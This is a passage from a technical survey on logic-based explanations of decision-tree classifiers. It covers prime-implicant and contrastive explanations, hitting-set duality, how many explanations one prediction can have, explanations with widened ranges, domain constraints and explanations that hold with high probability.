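Researchers usually justify the preference for short explanations by saying they help the reader. Izza and colleagues write that succinct explanations are "generally accepted to be easier to understand" and refer to the cognitive limits of human decision makers, though their experiments did not involve people. Audemard and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. That principle does not fit the problem very well, because it is meant for choosing between hypotheses that may be false. Both explanations of the orchid's classification are certainly true of the tree, so the shorter one is not more likely to be correct.

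Barceló and colleagues give a better reason, which is that a sufficient set with fewer features provides more information about the model. With yes-or-no features, each feature left out doubles the number of inputs that the explanation covers. In the orchid example, {x1, x4} covers four of the sixteen possible plants, while {x2, x3, x4} covers two. But when features have different numbers of values, a shorter explanation can cover fewer inputs. Fixing one feature that has a hundred possible values covers 1% of the possible inputs, while fixing two yes-or-no features covers 25%. As with the redundancy measurements, the share of possible inputs covered can also differ a lot from the share of real cases covered.

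Experiments with people give mixed results on whether shorter explanations are better. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) had people solve problems using decision tables, decision trees and rules. With larger models, people tended to answer less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, collected about 3,000 judgments from crowd workers on how plausible rules were. They found no strong preference for shorter rules, and in some domains a weak preference for longer ones.

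These results are compatible, since a person may work faster with a short rule and still find a longer one more convincing. For explaining a tree's prediction, being easy to use seems more important than being convincing. In the meningitis tree, for example, the full path looks more plausible than the patient's age and zone alone, but only because it includes irrelevant symptoms. But neither experiment shows whether people would do better with {x1, x4} than with {x2, x3, x4}. Huysmans and colleagues varied the size of whole models, and the crowd workers judged rules learned from data, not alternative explanations of one tree's prediction.

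The number of features is also only a rough measure of the effort an explanation takes to use. Someone identifying an orchid from a photograph can't smell it, so the longer explanation, which doesn't mention fragrance, may be the only one they can check. Arenas and colleagues similarly argue that no single kind of explanation suits every user and that the most informative one often combines several criteria. The MaxSAT formulation can account for such preferences if each soft condition is weighted by how hard its feature is to check. If fragrance has a weight of 3 and the other features have a weight of 1, fixing x1 and x4 has a total weight of 4, while fixing x2, x3 and x4 has a total weight of 3, so the solver returns the longer explanation.

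## When one prediction has many explanations

When a prediction has several correct explanations, a person can choose the shortest one or the one whose features are easiest to check. The orchid's classification had only two explanations, so a person could read both. For many predictions, reading them all is impossible because the number of prime-implicant explanations can grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

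### How many explanations there can be

Audemard and colleagues prove this with a lopsided tree with a spine of k tests. At each spine test except the last, the value 1 leads to the next spine test and the value 0 leads to a side test. The side tests and the last spine test lead to class 1 if their feature is 1, and to class 0 otherwise. Each test uses a different feature, and every feature is 1 in the instance.

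An input gets class 0 only if a spine feature and its side feature are both 0, or if the last spine feature is 0. An explanation must rule out all of these cases, so it fixes one feature from each of k − 1 separate pairs, plus the last spine feature. With two choices per pair, there are 2^(k − 1) explanations. They all have k features, so keeping only the shortest does not reduce their number.

The tree has n = 2k − 1 features, so the number of explanations is 2^((n − 1)/2). The published theorem gives 2^√(n − 1), which does not match its proof. For 41 features, the tree has 83 nodes, and the correct formula gives 1,048,576 explanations, while the published one gives about 80.

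That tree has paths of up to 21 tests, but shallow trees can have the same problem. Take a tree in which every path has d tests, every node tests a different feature, and each of the lowest tests gives class 1 if its feature is 1. Again every feature of the instance is 1. An explanation can fix the root's feature and then needs only an explanation for the subtree that the instance enters. Or it can leave the root's feature free and combine an explanation for one subtree with an explanation for the other. If N(d) is the number of explanations at depth d, then

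N(1) = 1 and N(d + 1) = N(d) + N(d)².

For depths one to six, this gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 explanations. Audemard and colleagues derive a lower bound of (3/2)^((n + 1)/2), rounded down, for a tree of this kind with n features. They state it for every instance, which is too strong, because the recursion requires both subtrees to give the predicted class. For a tree that tests x1, then x2 if x1 = 1 or x3 if x1 = 0, the bound is 2, but the instance (1,1,0) has only one explanation, {x1, x2}. The bound holds for the instance in which every feature is 1.

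In trees learned from data, the number of prime-implicant explanations per prediction varies widely. Huang and colleagues listed all the explanations for instances from 34 data sets, using trees with at most six tests per path. No instance had more than 38, and each tree averaged between one and nine per instance. Audemard and colleagues let their trees grow without a depth limit, and one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 explanations.

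Part of this gap comes from how the two groups count features. Audemard and colleagues treat every threshold condition as a separate feature, so their trees for the adult data use almost 3,000 features. At least one instance had more than 10²⁵ explanations. Huang and colleagues count 12 features in their version of the same data. With 12 features, an instance can have at most 924 explanations, since no explanation can contain another.

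When there are so many explanations, an arbitrary one can mislead. Audemard and colleagues show two explanations for the digit that differ in many pixels. Someone who saw only one would probably conclude that the pixels it leaves out did not matter, although another explanation may include them. Two explanations can even share no features, like {x1, x2} and {x3, x4} for the instance (1,1,1,1) in the running tree. If two people each got a different one, they might think that the classifier had contradicted itself.

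### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation shows what would have led to a different result. It is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction. Formally, a set Y can change the prediction if some input x has xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y and κ(x) ≠ c.

The four contrastive explanations for (1,1,1,1) are {x1, x3}, {x1, x4}, {x2, x3} and {x2, x4}, and each shares a feature with both prime-implicant explanations, {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}. This is an example of hitting-set duality: the prime-implicant explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. The proof works for any classifier whose inputs can combine feature values freely:

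1. A set S is sufficient exactly when the features outside S cannot change the prediction. This follows directly from the two definitions.
2. Suppose S is sufficient. It must share a feature with every contrastive explanation Y, because otherwise one could change the prediction by changing Y while keeping all of S fixed.
3. Suppose S is not sufficient. Then the features outside S can change the prediction. Removing superfluous features from that outside set leaves a contrastive explanation that shares nothing with S.
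4. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal ones are the prime-implicant explanations.
5. For the other direction, a set that can change the prediction must share a feature with every prime-implicant explanation, since any explanation it missed would still guarantee the prediction. If a set cannot change the prediction, the features outside it are sufficient and so contain a prime-implicant explanation that the set misses.

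Izza and colleagues trace the idea to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosis, which explains a system's fault by finding the smallest sets of components that could have caused it.

For a decision tree, contrastive explanations are easy to find. To send the instance down an opposing path, one must change every feature in that path's conflict set, and no other changes are needed. So each opposing path yields at most one contrastive explanation. A program can find them all by listing the conflict sets and deleting any that contain another. Huang and colleagues and Audemard and colleagues independently proved in 2021 that this takes polynomial time. For (1,1,1,1), the paths Q1 to Q4 yield one contrastive explanation each. For (1,0,1,1), only {x3} and {x4} remain, because the other two conflict sets contain one of them.

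The lopsided tree with 41 features has 21 contrastive explanations, although the instance has over a million prime-implicant ones. Contrastive explanations can also outnumber prime-implicant ones. In the trees that Arenas and colleagues used for their proof about query languages, an instance has two prime-implicant explanations with no feature in common. If each has ten features, there are 100 contrastive explanations, one for each way of pairing a feature from the first with a feature from the second. But the tree must then have at least 100 opposing paths, so the list of contrastive explanations is still no longer than the tree.

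A contrastive explanation names the features to change but not their new values. This makes no difference for yes-or-no features, which have only one other value, but it can matter for features with more. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) describe a classifier that suggests an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it suggests the cinema for a friend who likes reading. It would suggest the mountains if the friend liked skiing, but it would still suggest the cinema if the friend liked climbing. The activity is a contrastive explanation because some change to it alters the suggestion, even though not every change does. With a tree, a program can read suitable new values from the conditions on the opposing path.

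### Listing the prime-implicant explanations

Once a program has the contrastive explanations, it can compute their minimal hitting sets to get the prime-implicant ones. Huang and colleagues point to an algorithm by Fredman and Khachiyan that does this in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows slightly faster than a polynomial in the combined size of the two lists. For practical use, they propose a method that finds both kinds of explanation with a solver for Boolean formulas:

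1. The solver divides the features into fixed and free ones in any way that obeys the rules recorded so far. At the start there are no rules.
2. The program searches the tree to check whether the free features can change the prediction.
3. If they cannot, the fixed features are sufficient. The program reduces them to a prime-implicant explanation and adds the rule that at least one of its features must be free in future.
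4. If they can, the program reduces the free features to a contrastive explanation and adds the rule that at least one of its features must be fixed in future.
5. The program repeats these steps until no division obeys all the rules.

Every round produces a new explanation. For (1,1,1,1), the solver finds a division on each of the first six calls, giving two prime-implicant and four contrastive explanations, and finds none on the seventh. On the 34 shallow trees, listing all the explanations took less than a tenth of a second for every instance. But no method can quickly list the half a trillion explanations for the digit. Even at a million per second, it would take more than five days, and the list would be too long for anyone to read.

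### Necessary and relevant features

Audemard and colleagues therefore summarise the explanations without listing them. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one prime-implicant explanation of the instance, and necessary if it appears in all of them. For (1,1,1,1), all four features are relevant and none is necessary. For (1,0,1,1), x3 and x4 are necessary, and x1 and x2 are irrelevant.

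By duality, the contrastive explanations determine which features are necessary and which are relevant. A feature is necessary exactly when it forms a contrastive explanation by itself, because changing it alone can change the prediction only if every prime-implicant explanation contains it. A feature is relevant exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation. If feature i belongs to a contrastive explanation Y, then removing i from Y leaves a set that shares no feature with some prime-implicant explanation. Y does share a feature with that explanation, so the shared feature must be i. The same argument with the two kinds of explanation swapped proves the converse.

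This shortcut depends on having a tree. For a classifier given as an arbitrary "or" of "and"s, Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a feature is relevant is at least as hard as every problem in a class thought to extend beyond NP. According to *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025), the question is also hard for a kind of decision diagram whose branches can rejoin, although the necessary features are still easy to compute.

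The table shows results from Audemard and colleagues for three data sets. The mnist49 data set contains images of handwritten fours and nines. The first row is an average per tree, the last is a maximum, and the others are medians per instance.

| | compas | recidivism | mnist49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions used in the tree | 46 | 148 | 268 |
| Relevant conditions | 16 | 60 | 91 |
| Necessary conditions | 3 | 6 | 9 |
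| Contrastive explanations | 13 | 54 | 61 |
| Prime-implicant explanations | 16 | 10,387 | 7,392,384 |
| Most prime-implicant explanations for one instance | 444 | 9,734,080 | 715,892,613,696,000 |

A typical explanation on mnist49 has 22 conditions, so it leaves out about three quarters of the relevant ones. On compas it has 6 conditions out of 16. The necessary conditions are usually too few to guarantee the prediction. If they did guarantee it, they would be the instance's only explanation.

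A finer measure, explanatory importance, is the share of an instance's prime-implicant explanations that contain a given condition. It is 1 for a necessary condition and 0 for an irrelevant one. To compute it, Audemard and colleagues build a formula whose solutions correspond one-to-one to the explanations, then use the program D4 to count the solutions without listing them. On 87 of their 90 data sets, this always finished within the limit of 100 seconds per instance. They draw the results as a heat map. For one digit with 19,115,685 explanations, the map highlights 94 relevant conditions, 6 of them necessary. PyXAI, the solver-based tool that Takemura and colleagues used for comparison, also provides these counts.

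The heat map is easy to read, but it does not show which features together guarantee the prediction. For (1,1,1,1), every feature has an importance of one half, and the scores would be the same if the explanations were {x1, x3} and {x2, x4}.

A feature that is sufficient by itself can also have low importance. Suppose a tree predicts class 1 if x1 is 1, or if x2 and at least one of x3 to x12 are 1. When all the features are 1, the prediction has eleven explanations: {x1}, and ten that pair x2 with one of x3 to x12. The importance of x1 is therefore only 1/11, while that of x2 is 10/11, even though only x1 guarantees the prediction by itself.

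### Choosing one explanation

Most people who ask for an explanation will still want only one, but they may prefer different ones. *Impact of Weight Functions on Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees* (Bounia, Goliot and Chafik, 2023) illustrates this with a loan application. The applicant has no permanent contract (x1), is over 50 (x2), earns less than 35K a year (x3) and has not repaid an earlier loan (x4). The tree refuses the loan, and there are three explanations, each of which combines the unpaid loan with two of the other three facts. One banker wants to leave out age because the applicant cannot change it, and so chooses {x1, x3, x4}. Another wants the explanation to mention the unpaid loan, and so accepts any of the three. A third wants it to mention both age and the unpaid loan, and so accepts {x1, x2, x4} or {x2, x3, x4}.

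The explanation without age is still not good advice, because {x2, x3, x4} would guarantee a refusal even if the applicant got a permanent contract. The contrastive explanations are more useful here. Under two of them, she could repay the earlier loan, or get a permanent contract and a higher income. The other two would require her to be younger.

*On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2022) describes four ways to express a preference. A user can list the features that an explanation may contain, state a logical condition that it must satisfy, rank features by preference, or give each feature a weight. A list of allowed features is easy to apply to a single tree. The program lets all the excluded features vary and checks whether the rest are sufficient for the prediction. If they are, it runs the removal algorithm on them, and if not, no acceptable explanation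 exists. A ranking, like the preferences discussed earlier, only changes the order in which the algorithm tries to remove features, while weights generally require an optimising solver.

The paper recommends excluding protected features, such as whether a college applicant comes from a rich town, from explanations where possible, and treats a decision as biased if every explanation includes one. By duality, if a feature appears in every explanation, changing it alone would reverse the decision, so this is a reasonable test of a single decision. But excluding protected features could also hide how the classifier works. A college could leave the town out of every explanation that doesn't need it, even if the town is relevant to most of its decisions. Anyone checking for bias should therefore ask which features are relevant, as well as read the explanation the college chose to give.

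The paper's experiments used random forests and the majority explanations described earlier. On a heart-disease data set, an instance had about 42 shortest explanations on average, but only 1.3 or 1.4 best ones once the features had different weights. Almost any unequal weights will break ties, so this reduction is less impressive than it looks. Bounia and colleagues found a similar reduction for single trees whichever weights they used. Some of their weights were random, and others came from sources such as feature-attribution scores and the frequency of words in feature names. Neither paper tested the preferences of actual users.

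Both papers convert scores into weights in a way that can also change which explanation ranks first. Solvers need positive whole numbers, so the papers add a constant to every feature's score and then multiply to remove decimals. They assume that this preserves the order of the explanations, but the constant is added once per feature, so longer explanations gain more. Bounia and colleagues, who look for the highest total, give example scores of 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.1 for four features. Applied to the orchid, these scores give {x1, x4} a total of 0.4 and {x2, x3, x4} a total of 0. Their formula adds 1.2 to each score, which raises the totals to 2.8 and 3.6 and ranks the longer explanation first.

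Bounia and colleagues also measured the distance between the explanations preferred under different weights. The average distances on two data sets were at most half a feature, and they concluded that explanations of tree predictions tend to be similar. But they defined the distance between two groups of explanations as the distance between the closest pair, so it is zero whenever the groups share an explanation, however different the rest are. The same problem appears in the loan example, where the second banker's distance from each of the others is zero, although the first and third bankers have no acceptable explanation in common.

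## Numerical features and inputs that cannot occur

The explanations so far fix each feature at the instance's exact value. This is the only option for a yes-or-no feature, but for a numerical feature the condition is far too narrow. If a tree only checks whether somebody is over 25, it treats a 25-year-old and a 19-year-old alike, so the prediction does not depend on the person being exactly 25.

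Izza and colleagues illustrate this with the tree mentioned earlier that predicts whether a released prisoner will reoffend:

```
four or more prior offences: yes
at most three prior offences
    age over 25: no
    age at most 25
        juvenile crimes: yes
        no juvenile crimes
            two or three prior offences: yes
            one prior offence or none: no
```

The tree predicts "yes" for a 25-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes. The only prime-implicant explanation consists of prior offences and age, but there are three ways to state it. In the data, prior offences range from 0 to 38 and ages from 18 to 96, which makes 3,081 combinations of the two.

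| Form of the explanation | Prior offences | Age | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 2 | 25 | 1 |
| Ranges on the path | 2 or 3 | 18 to 25 | 16 |
| Widest ranges | 2 to 38 | 18 to 25 | 296 |

All three forms guarantee "yes". The path's upper limit of three offences comes from the test at the root. It is redundant because anyone with more than three gets "yes" immediately. It is also misleading, since a reader could think that a fourth offence would have counted in the prisoner's favour. Izza and colleagues noticed in 2022 that the limit was unnecessary, but left finding the widest ranges to later work.

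### Widening the ranges

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, provide a method for finding the widest ranges. An inflated explanation starts from a prime-implicant explanation X and gives each feature j in X a set Eⱼ of allowed values, which includes the instance's own value. The sets must satisfy the following condition:

for every input x, if xⱼ is in Eⱼ for each feature j in X, then κ(x) = c.

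They must also be as large as possible, so that adding any other value to any of them would break the guarantee.

For a tree, the search for these sets is short. The thresholds divide each numerical feature into intervals, and the tree treats all values within an interval alike. A program starts with the intervals that contain the instance's values, tries to add each of the others, and keeps those that preserve the guarantee. In the reoffending tree, the intervals for prior offences are 0–1, 2–3 and 4–38, and those for age are 18–25 and 26–96. For the 25-year-old with two prior offences, the program makes three attempts:

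- Adding 4–38 offences preserves the guarantee.
- Adding 0–1 offences breaks it, because a young person with no offences of any kind gets "no".
- Adding ages 26–96 breaks it, because a 40-year-old with two offences gets "no".

Each attempt takes one search of the tree, like a step of the removal algorithm. If all the features are numerical, there are at most as many attempts as thresholds. The whole task therefore still takes polynomial time.

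The order in which the ranges are widened can change the explanation. Suppose a tree approves a loan if the applicant earns at least 40K and owes at most 10K, or earns at least 30K and owes at most 5K. For an applicant who earns 45K and owes 3K, widening the income range first gives "earns at least 30K and owes at most 5K", while widening the debt range first gives "earns at least 40K and owes at most 10K". Each explanation covers some applicants that the other does not.

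Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests of 100 trees, trained on 38 data sets. It widened explanations on all but three, which were artificial and had only yes-or-no features, so there was nothing to widen. Widening took 7.1 seconds on average, or about 3.4 seconds without one very slow data set. It sometimes took much longer than finding the original explanation, as on the vowel data, where it took 28 seconds against 1.3. The explanations often gained hundreds of intervals, partly because 100 trees divide each feature finely, and these counts don't measure what share of a feature's range the intervals covered.

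*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) replaces the complete reason (the "or" of all a decision's prime-implicant explanations) with a general reason. Its conditions may allow several values of a feature, as long as the instance's own value is among them. The general reason is the weakest combination of such conditions, joined by "and" and "or", that guarantees the prediction. A general sufficient reason is a prime implicant of the general reason such that no other prime implicant uses only some of its features.

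One of their examples is a tree that predicts whether patients are susceptible to a disease. Susan is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight, and the tree predicts that she is susceptible. One prime-implicant explanation is that she is at least 55 and has blood type A. The corresponding general sufficient reason is that she is at least 55 and has blood type A or B, which also shows that the prediction would have been the same with type B.

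General sufficient reasons and inflated explanations are the same when each feature has finitely many values or intervals. Both use a set of features from which none can be removed, and make the allowed values as broad as the guarantee permits. The widening program finds one such explanation at a time, while the general reason contains them all.

Ji and Darwiche also make contrastive explanations more precise, using general necessary reasons that specify which changes reverse a decision. Susan's weight and blood type form a contrastive explanation, but only three of the six ways to change both would reverse the decision. One general necessary reason shows that the decision becomes no whenever her blood type is O and she is not overweight.

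### Thresholds as separate features

A common alternative is to replace each numerical feature with one yes-or-no feature per threshold. Explanations then contain ranges from the start, but the new features depend on one another, and an algorithm that ignores this can produce redundant conditions.

In the running tree, let x1 mean "over 30" and x2 mean "over 50", and consider the instance (1,1,0,0). Its only prime-implicant explanation is {x1, x2}, or "over 30 and over 50". "Over 30" is redundant because everyone over 50 is also over 30, but the removal algorithm keeps it because the input (0,1,0,0), which describes somebody over 50 but not over 30, gets class 0. Four of the tree's sixteen inputs are impossible in this way, and once they are excluded, {x2} is sufficient.

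Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees*, give an example in which separate thresholds are useful. A tree grants a loan to anyone who earns at least 40K, and to anyone who earns at least 30K and has repaid an earlier loan. Alice earns 45K and has repaid a loan. If income is a single feature with exact values, her only explanation is "income = 45K". With separate thresholds, there are two:

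- She earns at least 40K.
- She earns at least 30K and has repaid an earlier loan.

Alice's only general sufficient reason is that she earns at least 40K. The other explanation fails the requirement about features, because it uses income and repayment while income alone is enough. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) explains that this requirement is meant to ensure that restricting a general sufficient reason to the instance's exact values always gives an ordinary prime-implicant explanation. But Alice would learn from the discarded explanation that she would still get the loan if her income fell to 35K, which she may well want to know.

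Separate thresholds can also produce advice that is impossible to follow. Bob has repaid a loan but earns only 20K, so the tree refuses him. If the 30K and 40K thresholds were independent, he could get the loan by changing only "at least 40K" to true, while still earning less than 30K. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) use background knowledge to exclude such inputs. Bob's only contrastive explanation is then the 30K threshold.

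### Sufficiency under domain constraints

A domain constraint is a known fact that rules out some combinations of feature values, such as "over 50" implying "over 30". Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, treat the classifier as undefined on the inputs that a constraint rules out. Let C be the set of possible inputs, which must include the instance. A set S of features is then sufficient under the constraint if the following holds:

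for every input x in C, if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in S, then κ(x) = c.

Under the constraint, a prime-implicant explanation is again a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. To check this, it is still enough to test removing each feature on its own.

Assigning every impossible input to the predicted class gives the same explanations as leaving the classifier undefined on those inputs. Existing programs can therefore handle constraints without changing their method. Assigning impossible inputs to another class would be a serious mistake, because the explanation would then also have to guarantee that the input is possible. For (1,1,0,0), the explanation would have to include "over 30" again.

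A constraint that rules out impossible inputs can shorten the shortest explanation but never lengthen it. A set of features that guarantees the prediction for all inputs also guarantees it for the possible ones, though some of its features may become redundant. The reduction can be large. Suppose the class is 1 exactly when all n features are 1, and a constraint states that if x1 = 1, all the other features are 1 too. When every feature is 1, the explanation shrinks from n features to one. The number of explanations, however, can increase or decrease.

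Gorji and Rubin measured the effect on a tree trained on the records of 6,945 patients with head injuries. The tree predicts whether a patient will have made at least a moderate recovery after six months, and it was correct for 76% of the test cases. They turned each category, such as an age group, into a yes-or-no feature and added the constraint that every patient belongs to exactly one age group and to exactly one category of every other categorical feature. The table shows how long the shortest explanations were.

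| Conditions in the shortest explanation | Ignoring the constraint | Using the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 56% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% |
| 5 | 44% | 7% |

On average, this shortens explanations from about 4.2 conditions to 3.5. But the table omits the 95% of instances whose explanations had at most two conditions. The study also counted 109,120 instances, many more than there were patients, so most were combinations of values that no patient in the data had. The constraint only describes how the categories were encoded, so part of the reduction just removes redundancy that the encoding introduced.

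A shorter explanation under a constraint may also cover fewer cases. For one patient, the tree's path had five conditions, and the explanation without the constraint had four: not in age group 6, not in age group 7, and a certain category for each of motor response and pupils. With the constraint, "in age group 1" could replace the two age conditions, which left three conditions but covered only age group 1 instead of groups 1 to 5. Treating age as one feature with a set of allowed values avoids this choice between brevity and coverage, because "age group 1 to 5" is then a single condition.

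Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints*, therefore compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs each one explains. By this standard, the explanation with age group 1 is worse because the other covers all the same patients and more. But finding explanations with the best coverage is harder. According to Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, the problem is in general complete for a complexity class thought to extend beyond NP.

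For their other case study, which has more complex constraints, Gorji and Rubin trained a tree to recognise finished games of tic-tac-toe that x has won. The tree had separate features for an x and an o in each square, so some explanations included both "x in the top left" and "no o in the top left". Adding the constraint that no square contains both symbols reduced one explanation from six conditions to four.

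They then added the rule that x moves first and the players take turns. For a game that x had won with the top row, one explanation was now that the centre, middle right and bottom middle were empty and the bottom right contained an o. This implies that x won. O cannot have won, because every line through the bottom right has an empty square and o has made at most two other moves. The game was not a draw, because the board is not full. But most people would rather hear about the three x's in the top row. When an explanation relies on constraints, the reader has to know them and may have to do some of the reasoning.

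### What constraints cost to compute

To check whether a set S is sufficient for a tree's prediction, a program can still consider each opposing path separately. It checks whether any input could satisfy the path's conditions and the constraints while matching the instance's values on S. If no opposing path has such an input, S is sufficient. For {x2} in the example with ages, Q3 and Q4 require x2 to be 0, which contradicts x2 = 1. Q1 and Q2 require x1 to be 0, which the constraint rules out for anyone over 50.

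This check is fast if the constraints are Horn clauses, the kind of rule used in the solver encoding described earlier. The program starts with the given conditions and applies rules such as "if A and B, then C" until it finds a contradiction or has nothing left to add. If there is no contradiction, it can construct a possible input by giving the value 0 to every feature that was not forced to be 1. This works because a rule can only be broken if all its "if" conditions are true, and in that case the program has already applied it.

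A rule such as "A or B must be true" is not a Horn clause. Setting both to 0 would break it, so the program may have to try both alternatives, and many such rules can create exponentially many combinations. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues prove that with arbitrary constraints, finding even one prime-implicant explanation is NP-hard for a tree with a single test. Checking whether any possible input reaches the other leaf can be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary logical formula can be satisfied.

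The table summarises their results. A pairwise constraint is an "or" of two conditions, such as "not over 50, or over 30".

| Task | No constraints | Pairwise | Horn | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one prime-implicant explanation | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Find a shortest explanation | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find one contrastive explanation | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
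| Find a smallest contrastive explanation | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| List all contrastive explanations | polynomial | polynomial | exponential | exponential |

The constraints between thresholds of a numerical feature are all pairwise, so they don't change the complexity of any task in the table. The same is true of the constraint that a categorical feature has at most one value. Also requiring the feature to have at least one of the listed values adds a constraint that isn't pairwise when more than two values are listed, but finding a single explanation of either kind still takes polynomial time.

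Constraints make contrastive explanations harder to list because one change may force others. Suppose a tree tests only x0, and all the instance's features are 1. For each of 20 pairs of other features, a Horn constraint states that both can be 1 only if x0 is 1. Changing x0 to 0 then requires changing one feature in each pair to 0. With two choices per pair, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, contrastive explanations, although the tree has only two leaves. If the pairs overlap, finding the smallest set of changes is a hitting-set problem.

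### When a constraint is wrong

Gorji and Rubin assume that constraints are hard, meaning that no input violates them. If one does, the explanation's guarantee can fail. Suppose that in the running tree, a program computes "over 30" from a date of birth, while "over 50" comes from a tick box on a form. Somebody aged 25 who ticks the box by mistake and has x3 = 0 gets class 0, although the explanation "over 50" guarantees class 1. The explanation {x1, x2}, which does not rely on the constraint, remains correct because it does not apply to this person, who is not recorded as over 30.

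It is safer to leave out a constraint that is in doubt. Adding a false constraint can make an explanation wrong, whereas omitting a true one keeps it correct but can make it longer than necessary.

How certain a constraint is depends on where it comes from. If the tree compares one stored number with two thresholds, the constraint linking the two comparisons is true by definition. Lists of categories are less certain. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues point out that one can reasonably assume a traffic light is always red, yellow or green, but not that the shirt colours in a data set are the only ones that exist. PyXAI's documentation page *Theories* describes constraints that come from either the types of the features or experts. State and colleagues let users express their background knowledge as linear constraints on numerical features, which makes the tool more flexible but also makes the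 guarantee depend on the user's beliefs.

Constraints about human behaviour are riskier. One of Gorji and Rubin's examples is that doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together. This constraint shortens "the patient takes drug A and not drug B" to "the patient takes drug A". But if a doctor does prescribe both, the shorter explanation no longer guarantees the prediction, and somebody may need a reliable explanation precisely because the combination is unusual.

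Programs can also learn constraints from data. In *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025) extract association rules, which describe feature values that tend to occur together, and use them to improve predictions and explanations. But a rule with no exceptions in the data may still have exceptions elsewhere. If a rule held in all 300 cases to which it applied, its true exception rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. An explanation that depends on such a rule is therefore a claim about what is likely, and giving rare inputs a low weight would represent it more accurately than excluding them.

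Even a true constraint can hide relevant information. If pregnancy implies being a woman, an explanation can mention the pregnancy and drop the patient's sex as redundant, even when the tree tests both. Someone checking for bias by looking for an explanation without protected features would then find one, although the decision still depends on a fact that reveals the patient's sex. An explanation that uses constraints should therefore list them, so that readers can check whether they are true and see what the program left out because of them.

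## Explanations that hold with high probability

Excluding impossible inputs shortens some explanations, but a full guarantee can still take more conditions than a person can use. One instance in the farm-ads data needed 99 conditions. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) aim for about seven features, give or take two, a classic estimate of how much people can keep in mind at once. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) put the limit at four or five. Letting the prediction change for a small share of inputs can bring explanations below such limits.

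Requiring an explanation to hold only with high probability can make it much shorter. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, describe a linear classifier with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has weight 1,000 and the others have weight 1 each. The classifier predicts class 1 if the weights of the features that are 1 add up to at least 1,250. When all the features are 1, an explanation that guarantees the prediction must include the first feature and any 250 others. But if each of the others is 1 half the time, the first feature alone gives class 1 with a probability of at least 0.999999.

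### Definition and a worked example

Let δ be a number between 0 and 1, and let x be a random input. A set S of features is a probabilistic explanation for the instance v at level δ if

Pr[ κ(x) = c, given that xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in S ] ≥ δ.

Such a set is also called a δ-sufficient reason, a δ-relevant set or a weak probabilistic abductive explanation. If δ is 1 and every input has a nonzero probability, the definition is the same as that of a sufficient set.

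The probability depends on how one draws the random input. Most work on trees assumes that the features are independent and that all values of a feature are equally likely. The probability is then the share of matching inputs that get class c. In the running tree, the instance (1,0,1,1) gives these values:

| Features fixed | Matching inputs | Of these, class 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 7 | 7/16 |
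| x3 | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| x2, x3 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| x1, x3 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| x3, x4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Fixing x2 as well as x3 lowers the probability from 5/8 to 1/2, because x2 = 0 rules out one of the two ways to get class 1. Adding a true fact about the instance can therefore turn a good explanation into a bad one, so monotonicity fails.

Without monotonicity, testing single removals no longer proves that a set is minimal. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* gives an example with three features, in which the tree predicts class 0 if exactly two features are 1 and class 1 otherwise. For the instance (1,1,1), fixing all three features gives a probability of 1, fixing any one or two of them gives 1/2, and fixing none gives 5/8, since five of the eight inputs get class 1. At δ = 5/8, removing any single feature from the full set lowers the probability below the threshold,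 although removing all three keeps it at 5/8.

A minimal probabilistic explanation can also include a feature that no prime-implicant explanation of the instance contains. In the running tree at δ = 0.7, the set {x1, x3} qualifies and is minimal because neither feature is enough alone, but the only prime-implicant explanation is {x3, x4}. Fixing x1 = 1 raises the probability of class 1 because x2 might also be 1, but this instance has x2 = 0 and so does not take that path to class 1.

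To avoid this, a program can start from a prime-implicant explanation and only remove features from it. If it starts from {x3, x4}, it must keep both features at δ = 0.7, but either one alone is enough at δ = 0.6. This restriction can exclude shorter explanations, but the original explanation needed every remaining feature to guarantee the prediction.

### Why the probability is easy to compute for a tree

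Each input follows only one path, so the probability of the predicted class is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that lead to it. If the features are independent, the probability of a path is a product with one factor per tested feature. For a fixed feature, the factor is 1 if the instance's value meets the path's conditions on that feature and 0 if it doesn't. For a free feature, the factor is the share of its values that meet those conditions.

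With only x3 fixed at 1, the three paths to class 1 in the running tree contribute the following:

- P1 needs x1 = 0 and x4 = 1, which has a probability of 1/4.
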